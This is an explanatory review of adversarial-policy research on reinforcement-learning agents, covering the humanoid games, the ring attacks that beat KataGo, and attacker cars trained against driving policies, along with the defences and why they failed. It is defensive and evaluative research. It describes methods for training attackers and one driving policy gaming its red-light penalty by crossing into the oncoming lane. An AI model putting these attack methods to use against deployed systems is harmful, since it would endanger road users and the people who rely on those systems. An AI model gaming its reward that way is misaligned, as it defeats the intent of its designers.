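To repair the weakness, the researchers fine-tuned the runner for another 20 million steps, with half of the games against the attacker and half against a normal blocker. The attacker's win rate fell from 87 per cent (given as 86 in some parts of the paper) to about 10. The runner became moderately worse against the normal blocker, which now won 57 per cent of games, up from 48. A second runner, fine-tuned against the attacker alone, resisted it equally well but lost its ability to play against a normal blocker.

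They then froze the repaired runners and trained new attackers against them from scratch. The new attackers won at least as often as the first had, and also beat the original runner. They won differently, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave takes this as a sign that the repair had made the runner meaningfully more robust, because an attacker could no longer win by its pose alone. That seems right as a description of what the runner had learned, but given how often the new attackers won, anyone relying on the repaired runner would be no better off.

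This cycle of attack, repair and renewed attack covered only one runner in one game, so it doesn't show whether further rounds would have produced an unbeatable runner. Nearly all later defences were likewise designed against one known attack, according to *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which leaves the attacker free to design another. The pattern recurred with Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a defence stopped one attacker completely, but repeating the attack produced a new attacker that beat the defended program.

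### What a failed attack proves

Let $V(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$ be the victim's win rate against a given opponent, and let $V^*$ be the highest win rate that any victim policy could guarantee against every opponent. The exploitability of a policy is the distance between that guarantee and the policy's own worst case:

$$\text{Expl}(\pi_\nu) = V^* - \min_{\pi_\alpha} V(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha).$$

For a humanoid game nobody can compute the minimum, because it covers every possible opponent. A trained attacker $\hat\pi_\alpha$ is just one of those opponents. The worst one does at least as much damage, so

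$$V^* - V(\pi_\nu, \hat\pi_\alpha) \leq \text{Expl}(\pi_\nu).$$

A trained attacker therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability. The runner in You Shall Not Pass won 14 per cent of games against its attacker, so its worst-case win rate is 14 per cent or lower. The result also shows that the runner and the normal blocker had not reached a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The blocker's side could raise its win rate from 47 to 86 per cent by switching to the attacker's policy.

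If the attack fails, the inequality still holds but is of little use. Suppose a tester's best attacker wins 40 per cent of games. An opponent the tester did not find might win 41 per cent, or all of them. Playing more games against the same attacker would measure its win rate more precisely, but would not show how much better another opponent could do. Similarly, the Ants may be robust, or may only have resisted this particular search.

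Stronger searches have found more effective attacks. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out that many competitive games are not exactly zero-sum. For example, if both players lose points for a draw, an attacker that maximises only its own score will avoid draws even when they would hurt the victim. Their attacker instead maximises its own expected reward minus the victim's. It won more often overall than the original method and also worked in the video game StarCraft II, but training it requires access to the victim's rewards.

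This fix is limited when the players share a task. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which an ordinary adversarial policy reduced every victim's score to zero by refusing to collect coins. We can't learn anything about the victim from such a result, and attacks on driving policies raise the same problem of who is at fault.

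*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write the attacker's reward function. In each round, GPT-4o proposes four reward functions, the attacker trains briefly with each, and GPT-4o picks the most effective as the starting point for the next round. The process needed only four rounds. A further stage identifies critical states, where a single random action by the victim would harm it most, and gives the attacker extra reward for influencing the victim in those states.

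In You Shall Not Pass, this attacker succeeded in 85 per cent of games, compared with 51 per cent for one trained only on wins and losses, the method Gleave and colleagues had used. A tester who ran only the simpler attack would have put the runner's worst-case win rate at 49 per cent, when it was 15 per cent or lower. The comparison is weaker evidence for the language model, because the simple attack had reached 86 per cent in the original experiments. Differences in the victims, the length of training or the choice between best and average attackers could explain why it reached only 51 per cent here. In three simulated highway tasks, the new method succeeded in 54 to 60 per cent of runs and the simple attack in 27 to 33 per cent.

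### Training against more than one opponent

Gleave and colleagues had suggested that training a victim against a larger and more varied set of opponents might protect it better than training it against one attacker at a time. Czempin and Gleave tested this in Laser Tag, a grid game in which two players score by hitting each other with a beam. An attacker needed almost twice as much training to beat a victim trained against 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play. However, the defender had to train all 80 opponents for as long as the victim, which multiplied the computation by 81, and attackers that kept training still won eventually. In Simple Push, two opponents protected the victim as well as sixteen did. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broadly different strategies a game allows, which would be hard to count for a road junction.

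Another approach is to aim directly for a Nash equilibrium, since in a zero-sum game no attacker can push an equilibrium policy below $V^*$. Repeated retraining is not guaranteed to reach one. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the victim wins if the coins match while the attacker wins if they differ. If the victim favours heads, the attacker learns to show tails. The victim then retrains to show tails, the attacker switches to heads, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. At the equilibrium both players choose at random with equal odds, but neither reaches it by always playing the best response to the other's last policy.

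*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains several policies for each side and updates each one against the strongest current opponent on the other side. The paper proves that, under stated conditions, the result approaches an equilibrium as training data increases. The method found the known equilibrium in all seven of the paper's toy games, including matching pennies. In the four MuJoCo games, Pong and StarCraft II, newly trained attackers did no better on average than the opponent the victim had trained with.

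The guarantee applies to two-player, zero-sum games and does not ensure any particular win rate. In You Shall Not Pass, one side won only 24 per cent of games against PATROL's own opponent, so a policy close to equilibrium may still lose three games in four if the game favours the other side. The protection also may not extend to games with more players. According to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PATROL's robustness collapsed in a multi-agent setting when the proportion of adversarial agents changed and the attackers retrained.

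Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, generalise the attack before they defend against it. Their attacker may have only partial control of the other player, as when someone hijacks a robot that partly resists. At each step the player follows the attacker's policy with probability $\epsilon$ and its normal policy otherwise. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, they prove that the victim's total discounted reward changes by at most

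$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound equals $20{,}000\,\epsilon$, while the largest possible total is 100. It is therefore informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.005, meaning the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200. In simulated sumo, an attacker with $\epsilon = 0.2$ disturbed the usual pattern of play far less than an attacker with full control and the same win rate. A monitor that checks for opponents lying on the ground could easily miss the attacker with partial control.

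Liu and colleagues' defence trains both sides at once but lets the attacker learn much faster than the victim. In matching pennies, if the victim favours heads, the attacker quickly switches to tails. The victim then moves only slightly towards tails before the attacker adjusts again. These small corrections bring the victim close to equal odds instead of swinging it from one extreme to the other. Liu and colleagues prove that, averaged over training, the victim's exploitability comes as close as desired to the lowest possible value, in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions.

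The proof assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for every action in every state. A humanoid's joints have a continuous range of positions, so its policy needs a neural network, which the proof does not cover. For simulated sumo, the researchers therefore relied on experiments, in which new attackers won less often against victims trained with their method than against victims trained with self-play and other standard methods. They trained these attackers with PPO, so the win rates again give only a lower bound on exploitability.

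## Go programs that lost again after being defended

The board game Go offers a harder test than simulated humanoids, which are clumsy by human standards and might have lost only because they were weak players. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it, plays far better than any human. Go is also zero-sum, so a program should not have to give up skill to become robust. After the first successful attack in 2022, both the program's developer and the researchers tried to defend KataGo.

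Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Searching with the victim's own network

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program can choose a move directly from these probabilities, or it can search ahead first. Each *visit* in the search adds one future position to a tree of possibilities. More visits make the program stronger, and with more than 128 per move it plays better than the best humans.

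Tony Wang and colleagues, who describe their attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained an attacker against it, as Gleave and colleagues had done with the humanoids. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Their attacker also searches ahead. When it is the attacker's turn in position $x$, the search explores the move $c$ with the highest value of

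$$\bar V(c) + k\, \pi_\alpha(c \mid x)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate of the attacker's prospects after move $c$, and $\pi_\alpha(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the attacker's network gives that move. $S$ counts the positions already examined, and the constant $k$ sets how much the search explores. Both the average and the counts leave out unfinished positions where the victim is to move. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has barely tried.

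An ordinary Go program uses the same kind of rule for its opponent's turns, on the assumption that the opponent will look for the best reply. The attacker's search instead draws the reply from KataGo's network:

$$c \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid x).$$

The attacker can therefore find lines of play that work only because KataGo tends to answer them badly. Its model of KataGo leaves out KataGo's own search, which would take too much computation to simulate at every step. The attacker trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to opponents that used more search visits.

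### A ring of stones

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, then passed as well, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. The researchers added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and this attacker then lost every test game. But the rule also stopped KataGo from passing in positions where it should pass because whoever moves first loses stones, and another attacker learned to set up such positions.

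Training the attacker against the version with the rule also produced a much more serious attack, which works with or without the rule. The attacker places a few stones that look lost, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which someone who has played for a few months might see. Instead it plays elsewhere, and its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

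This attacker won all 1,048 test games against KataGo playing without search and 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits to find a better move in five positions where it had made its losing mistake, it chose a losing move every time.

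Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs, and on a public Go server it ranked at about the level of a novice. As in the humanoid games, the players cannot be ranked from strongest to weakest, because the attacker beats a program that defeats professionals.

Training the attacker took about a million games and 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, or 10 per cent by a later, higher estimate of KataGo's training. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games and beat the strongest program then available on the server in 14 games out of 15. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat anyone. Other players have used the ring attack against several other leading Go programs.

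### Training on hand-built positions

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, added hand-built positions with such rings to the program's training, using them as the starting point for 0.08 per cent of games. By May 2023 the retrained network, without any search, beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games, according to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move, still by using a ring.

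*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up study by a team that included several of the same researchers. They tested Wu's defence after more training and added two of their own. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won at three levels of search by the victim. The last column gives the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it was built on, as a share of the victim's. Dashes mark combinations missing from the paper's summary of results.

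| Defence | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, last attacker in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
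| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, separately trained attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Different network design | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to take one back, but a rule of Go against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives an input that marks such moves as illegal.

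In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to the training data. By May the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older ring attacker to the May network, with less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train that network. The adapted attacker won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped.

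The defence probably made the attack harder for people. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network in a game shown on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, but KataGo was playing without search. According to the website, the attack requires more precision as KataGo searches more, and people find it difficult to learn.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Repairing a program's weaknesses one after another might eventually leave none to attack. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 version of KataGo and trained it with 18 per cent of its games against the ring attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker to beat the repaired version, repaired KataGo again, and continued for nine rounds.

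Each repaired version soon won more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits against the attacker it trained with, and it also beat all earlier attackers. But the last attacker, which no repair had covered, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. All nine attackers built rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A human who can beat one attacker can almost certainly beat the rest, but the network had to learn each variation separately. The network also lost some ordinary skill, and the 2022 version beat it in 66 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

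The nine repairs together took 282 days of computation on one graphics processor, and the nine attackers took 5,114 days. Nearly all the computation therefore went into finding new weaknesses rather than repairing known ones. Tseng and colleagues see some hope in this, because a faster way of generating attacks would let a defender train against many more of them.

The separately trained attacker had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the repairs and the extra search together gave real protection against this particular attack. Its progress had stalled by the end of training, but it may still have been able to improve, because the original ring attacker had also made little progress for several hundred processor-days before its win rate rose sharply.

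### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbouring patches. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings. A vision transformer can directly relate distant parts of the board, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play. With 65,536 visits, it played at roughly the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

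The original ring attacker, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Most of the compute behind the table's figure of 467 per cent was used to train the original attacker. The further training took 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

This result rules out the convolutional design as the sole cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself rarely faces a well-built ring, and its opponent misjudges rings in the same way, so neither side learns to exploit the mistake. They did not test this explanation. As next steps, they suggest training against a varied population of opponents or aiming directly for an equilibrium.

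All these results are now more than two years old. In May 2024 the KataGo project began releasing larger, stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack, and its news log shows that development continued in 2025. It is an open question whether a current version would lose to a newly trained attacker.

### What carries over to cars and robots

These Go programs lost to attackers despite being strong players. As the transformer trained, it became better at ordinary Go but more vulnerable to the original ring attacker. A driving policy may likewise improve in ordinary traffic without becoming safer against an attacker.

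The Go results also make it risky to assume that a software update will stop an attack. One ring attacker beat every KataGo network of the same design that its makers tested it against, across about a year of releases, until Wu added its positions to the training data. A carmaker that retrained its software on recordings of one dangerous manoeuvre could likewise block that manoeuvre but remain vulnerable to a variation that a human driver would see as the same trick.

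A standard that Tseng and colleagues call human robustness could help determine whether a driving policy or its attacker is to blame for a crash. An all-knowing observer chooses when a person of ordinary skill takes over from the system. The system fails the standard if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. For a car, testers would replay a crash in a simulator and hand control to ordinary drivers a few seconds beforehand. The policy made a mistake if most of them avoid the crash. If they crash too, the attacker may have made it unavoidable.

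Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go. This is plausible from the defender's side, because KataGo sees the whole board and has at most a few hundred legal moves, while a car must handle hidden road users and far more varied behaviour. KataGo can also search for longer before it moves, which helped against some of the attacks, but a driving policy that acts five times a second has little time to search.

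However, Go is also unusually convenient for the attacker. The simulated game is identical to the real one, and KataGo is free to download and can be played any number of times. An attacker on a public road who made one attempt every ten minutes, around the clock, would need about 19 years to match the million games played to develop the original ring attack. If the attack is trained in a simulator instead, it may depend on some inaccuracy in the simulated car or traffic and fail on the road.

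Needing so many attempts to find an attack protects a car only until someone finds one that other people can copy. Pelrine needed only the records of the attacking program's games against KataGo to beat programs that it had never trained against. If a driving policy had a weakness as simple as the ring, anyone with a car could exploit it once one person had found it with a good simulator.

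## Driving policies attacked by other vehicles

A car that gets hit may have done nothing wrong, unlike a Go program that loses to a novice. Any driver can ram a robotaxi at close range, so researchers who train attacking cars need a way to exclude ramming. Otherwise, they can learn little about the victim from a high crash rate.

### Which crashes count against the victim

Some crashes are easy to judge with a little mechanics. Suppose an attacker cuts in front of the ego vehicle and then holds a steady speed. The ego vehicle is closing at speed $v$, takes time $\tau$ to react and can brake at rate $b$. Braking alone prevents the crash if the gap at the moment of the cut-in is larger than

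$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, an ego vehicle that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs a gap of about 13.3 metres to avoid a collision by braking. If the attacker cuts in 20 metres ahead and the ego vehicle still hits it, the policy made a mistake. A collision after a cut-in at 8 metres is the attacker's fault, unless the ego vehicle could have swerved safely or seen the manoeuvre coming. This calculation does not cover an attacker that cuts in at 20 metres and then brakes hard, so a fair test has to constrain everything the attacker does, including after the cut-in.

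The simplest constraint is a limit on the attacker's acceleration and steering. This prevents sudden swerves, but a car that drifts slowly into its neighbour's lane stays within the limit. Requiring the attacker to obey traffic rules would prevent the drift, but it would also exclude much of what real drivers do, such as speeding, so a policy that copes with law-abiding attackers may still fail against ordinary rude driving. A more direct approach is to reward the attacker only for crashes that the ego vehicle could have avoided. However, training requires this judgement thousands or millions of times, so researchers can't test every crash on human drivers to see whether they would have done better.

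*AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier attempts. Kuutti and colleagues (2020) trained an attacker to cause rear-end collisions. The car behind usually gets the blame for such crashes, but a lead car that brakes hard enough at close range can cause one that the car behind could not avoid. Corso and colleagues (2019) used a reward based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving, to classify the tested car's failures.

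Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deal with fault through the attacker's own safety. Their attacker receives

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if only the victim crashes,} \\ 0.5 & \text{if both crash,} \\ -1 & \text{if only the attacker crashes,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This reward scheme discourages ramming less than it seems to. An attacker that can ram the victim every time earns 0.5 per run. A subtler attack, which either makes the victim crash alone or has no effect, earns more only if it works in over half of the runs. Against a careful victim, ramming may well be the better choice. A reward of zero or less for a joint crash would remove the incentive to ram.

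Srinivasan and colleagues first trained a victim on a simulated highway among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that makes a car accelerate towards its preferred speed while keeping a gap to the car ahead. They then froze the victim and trained attackers that lowered its reward. A new driver trained among the attackers earned more reward and lasted longer than the original victim, on average over 100 runs. They did not train a fresh attacker against this new driver, although fresh attackers had defeated the repaired humanoids and Go programs.

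### Two or three attackers against one car

Qiu and colleagues use the language model GPT-4o to try to make the attacker's reward account for fault. They give the model a description of a type of crash, including what would make the tested car responsible, and it writes six reward functions in code. They train attackers with each function, and a person then compares statistics and videos of the crashes and picks the best function. In the paper's worked example, the chosen function checks that the tested car was changing lanes to the left before the crash and whether it was to blame, and limits the attackers' steering and acceleration.

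Those checks were not enough. In this example, 62.33 per cent of the recorded runs were crashes that did not count against the victim. The researchers therefore trained a further reward model to tell the intended crashes from the rest. It gives each run a total score. If two runs score $s_1$ and $s_2$, the model's predicted probability that the first is the intended kind is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}.$$

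For example, scores of 2 and 0 give a probability of 88 per cent. Training on pairs of labelled runs raises the scores of intended crashes and lowers the scores of others. The attackers then lose reward for causing a crash other than the intended kind. In the worked example, the share of runs with the intended crash rose from 36.67 to 88.89 per cent.

The researchers attacked three driving policies. One used value iteration, which plans ahead with a model of how the traffic will move. Another used robust value iteration, which plans for the worst case among several such models. Only the third, a deep Q-network, learned by reinforcement learning. For each policy and type of crash, two or three attacking cars trained together for 10 million steps. The table shows how often the attackers caused the intended crash with the victim at fault, first in pairs and then in threes.

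| Scene and type of crash | Value iteration | Robust value iteration | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, left lane change | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 90% / 89% |
| Highway, right lane change | 95% / 90% | 88% / 91% | 100% / 12% |
| Highway, rear-end | 61% / 96% | 64% / 82% | 31% / 55% |
| Roundabout, left lane change | 7% / 3% | 8% / 4% | 9% / 0% |
| Roundabout, right lane change | 11% / 24% | 11% / 16% | 4% / 8% |
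| Roundabout, rear-end | 7% / 18% | 3% / 12% | 22% / 5% |

On the highway, the two planners did no better than the learned policy, so this kind of weakness is not unique to reinforcement learning. Planning for the worst case did not help much either, perhaps because it did not cover cars working together to cause a crash.

These rates depend on how well the attackers were trained. Two attackers made the deep Q-network crash during a right lane change in every run, while three did so in only 12 per cent. The third attacker could have kept out of the way, so three should be able to do at least about as well as two. The drop is more likely to mean that training failed to find an effective three-car attack than that the network was safer against three cars.

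The same caution applies to the low rates in the roundabout. With two attackers, an older method with a hand-written reward caused rear-end crashes against robust value iteration in 13.9 per cent of runs there, compared with 3.3 per cent for the new method. A tester who ran only the new method would have missed most of these crashes.

The rates also depend on how Qiu and colleagues define fault. Their criteria come from a language model and a human evaluator, and they did not test whether ordinary drivers would have avoided the same crashes. A victim that changes lanes into an occupied space is clearly at fault, but if the attacker starts to fill the space after the victim has begun to move over, fault depends on how much the attacker is allowed to accelerate.

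### Attackers with no stake in the victim's journey

Attackers can also pose as bystanders. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the attackers neither compete nor cooperate with the victims in their task, and affect them only through the shared surroundings. The paper suggests that a company might use such an attack to make a rival brand's cars crash.

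These attackers know less than Guo and colleagues' attacker, which needed the victim's reward. They have no access to the victim's reward or network and observe only part of the scene during a run, but they learn at the end how the victims fared. The researchers reward them for two things, damage to the victims and delay to the victims' task, with weights set by hand. To train them, the researchers need to know which moments of a run contributed to the result. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations, produces an estimate $m_t$ for each step from what the attackers observe. Training adjusts the network to minimise

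$$\Big(R - \sum_t m_t\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the result of the whole run. The estimates therefore have to add up to the known total, and the attackers receive feedback at every step instead of only at the end.

In tests on a highway with three victims, three attackers and two other cars, the method cut the victims' success rate from 100 to 12 per cent. At a junction with one victim, three attackers and two other cars, the rate fell from 72 to 28 per cent. The paper's introduction gives smaller reductions, of 80 and 40 per cent. The junction victim was already a weak driver, failing in 28 per cent of runs when nobody attacked it.

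The attackers have a "neutral" role in the task, but they still take up space on the road. Three cars driving side by side could hold up a victim indefinitely without touching it. The attackers' reward covers delay as well as damage, so they could learn to do something like this, a moving version of the cones in Denver. The success rates do not separate crashes from delays or show who was at fault, so they are better evidence that bystanders can disrupt a journey than that the victims drove badly.

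At the junction, the researchers also tested CAMP, a defence designed for attacks on a policy's inputs. The defended victim succeeded in 82 per cent of runs without an attack and 44 per cent under attack. Both figures are better than the undefended victim's, but the attackers still cut the defended victim's success rate by nearly half. The researchers tried retraining victims against the attackers only in the video game StarCraft II. Retraining raised the victims' success under attack from 0 to 80 per cent, but lowered their success without an attack from 95 to 35 per cent. One of the repaired runners in the humanoid game similarly lost its ability to play a normal opponent.

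### A driver trained among copies of itself

Self-play gives a driving policy far more experience than these victim policies had, and might make it harder to attack. The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Each copy of the policy received its own randomly chosen reward weights, so cautious and assertive copies shared the road.

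*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) summarises GIGAFLOW's results. In a long self-play test, its cars drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting collisions and departures from the road. The policy scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of routes in the driving simulator CARLA. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it scored 99.16 on a measure that GIGAFLOW's own developers put together. The recorded human drivers scored at most 99.07 on the same measure.

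These results are impressive, but the figure of 3 million kilometres was measured in traffic made up of copies of the same policy. The copies weight collisions and comfort differently, but they were trained together and may have learned the same conventions about who gives way. A car can drive a very long way without a crash if all the cars around it brake for it.

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) criticise the limited variety of GIGAFLOW's training. They point out that it used variants of a single synthetic road network, and that its scenes contained only stationary obstacles and road users driven by the policy, with no construction zones, clusters of crashed cars or jaywalkers. Wu and colleagues work at Applied Intuition, which has built a rival system that adds such hazards to real maps and also trains without human examples. They claim that their driver is the first fully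 learned policy to lead both a standard planning benchmark and a benchmark of rare, difficult situations. However, the jaywalkers in their simulator follow a rule and do not learn to exploit the driver.

### What the copies take for granted

Sisask and colleagues followed GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to put the policy on a real car. Each training scene placed 32 vehicles in a square 200 metres across. A vehicle that hit another at speed $v$, in metres per second, lost

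$$C\,(1 + 0.1v),$$

where $C$ was a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each driver. A driver with $C = 0.05$ lost only 0.1 for a collision at 10 metres per second, but gained 0.25 for reaching its next waypoint. Self-play of this kind therefore exposes a policy to reckless drivers. It does not expose it to drivers that gain from someone else's crash.

Even the reckless drivers caused trouble for careful ones. Near the end of training, 49 per cent of collisions involved a driver with $C$ below 0.1, although random pairing would put such a driver in only 19 per cent of pairs. The other driver's $C$ made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that one driver can do only so much to avoid a collision without the other's cooperation. The problem of fault therefore arises here too, because the careful driver may have been unable to avoid some of these crashes.

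The policy also did not reliably follow right-of-way rules. The researchers set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither changed speed. No cars crashed, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. Two copies of the policy can avoid a crash this way because each adjusts to the other. But a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait, and an attacker could pretend to give way and then accelerate.

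In CARLA, where the other cars were not trained through self-play, some of these habits failed. The policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time but then stayed where they were. Standoffs like this and tight turns left the policy stuck in 17 per cent of the test scenarios. An attacker could stop the car just by driving towards it and waiting. The policy had also learned to avoid the penalty for running a red light by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations examined.

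GIGAFLOW may not have these faults. The networks trained for Tartu were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, had not trained on CARLA's roads and scored far lower there. GIGAFLOW rarely ran red lights in CARLA, although Sisask and colleagues believe its red-light penalty worked in much the same way as theirs. Their results show that self-play can fail to teach some driving skills, though a larger system may learn some of them.

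### Failures that remain after 100 billion steps

Driving policies can still fail after extensive training. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a driver trained by self-play for 100 billion steps, counting each vehicle's steps separately. It tests the driver on 1,000 recorded scenes chosen for heavy interaction between vehicles, each with eight kinds of surrounding traffic. The driver completed 68.4 per cent of the runs, ran out of time in 23.1 per cent, caused a collision in 3.8 per cent and was in a collision not counted as its fault in 4.5 per cent. In the rest, it left the road.

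Running out of time is a milder failure than it sounds, because each run lasted only about nine seconds and the driver had to reach the point that the recorded vehicle had reached. Timeouts include cars that were merely slow as well as cars that would have waited at a junction indefinitely. Still, the researchers describe most of these failures as prolonged yielding or deadlock, the weakness that people exploit when they step in front of robotaxis.

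Wei and colleagues gave the driver another billion steps of self-play, and its average score barely changed. Their method, CounterPlay, returns to a moment between half a second and six seconds before a failure. It picks the latest stored moment when the policy's estimate of its future reward was still at or above the midpoint between its earlier peak and its value at the failure. The driver then tries again in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars react. A successful attempt counts only if it doesn't make another vehicle crash or leave the road, or do so earlier than it otherwise would have. The driver must then succeed again with fresh random choices before it learns to imitate the attempt.

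The table gives the average score out of 100 in each kind of traffic. A run scores zero if the driver misses its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and lane keeping.

| Surrounding traffic | Original driver | More self-play | CounterPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 49.0 | 50.9 | 59.7 |
| Separate policy trained with PPO | 66.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
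| SMART, a learned traffic model | 59.0 | 56.8 | 65.5 |
| Replayed recordings | 55.7 | 53.5 | 63.5 |
| Original driver, aggressive | 68.5 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
| Original driver, normal | 60.6 | 61.9 | 70.2 |
| Original driver, cautious | 49.4 | 51.0 | 56.7 |
| Original driver, mixed styles | 59.3 | 60.6 | 67.3 |
| Average | 58.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 |

In these scenes, extra self-play improved the driver's scores in all four kinds of traffic that its original network produced. In the other four kinds, its scores improved only against the Intelligent Driver Model and fell slightly in the rest, as one would expect if the driver were adapting to its own copies. But in 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the extra training improved its scores in all four of those other kinds too.

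CounterPlay turned 45.9 per cent of the original timeouts into successful runs, compared with 4.9 per cent for more self-play. The results are also relevant to the trade-off between caution and boldness that Waymo faces. Switching the original driver to its aggressive style raised its average score from 58.5 to 69.9, but the collisions it caused rose from 3.75 to 4.38 per cent of runs. With CounterPlay, the normal style scored almost as well and caused collisions in 2.57 per cent of runs. The driver had learned to be bolder only in particular situations where boldness had worked. Such situations may be rare when other drivers are trying to stop the car.

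### Rewarding cars for causing doubt

In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) make some of the cars in self-play act more like attackers. In every training run, half of the cars drive normally, while the other half also receive a reward for making their neighbours less certain. All the cars share one network, with an extra input that sets each car's role.

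To measure uncertainty, the researchers run the network five times on the same scene, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off. The more the five answers disagree about what to do and how well things are going, the higher the car's uncertainty $U$. At each step, a probing car earns the average change in uncertainty among its three nearest neighbours:

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big(U_j(t) - U_j(t-1)\big).$$

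Rewarding the change in $U$, rather than $U$ itself, prevents a probing car from collecting reward by following a neighbour that was already confused. The probing car has to create new confusion, and as the normal drivers adapt to one manoeuvre, the probing cars have to find another.

After 1.5 billion steps, the researchers set every car to its normal role and compared the policy with one trained by ordinary self-play. On nuPlan Val14, a set of recorded scenes not used to train either policy, the new policy scored 99.12 per cent and the ordinary one 97.97 per cent. On Argoverse 2, also not used in training, the scores were 82.39 and 78.03 per cent. On Waymo scenes held out from training, the new policy scored only 0.12 percentage points higher, though other scenes from the same dataset had been used to train it.

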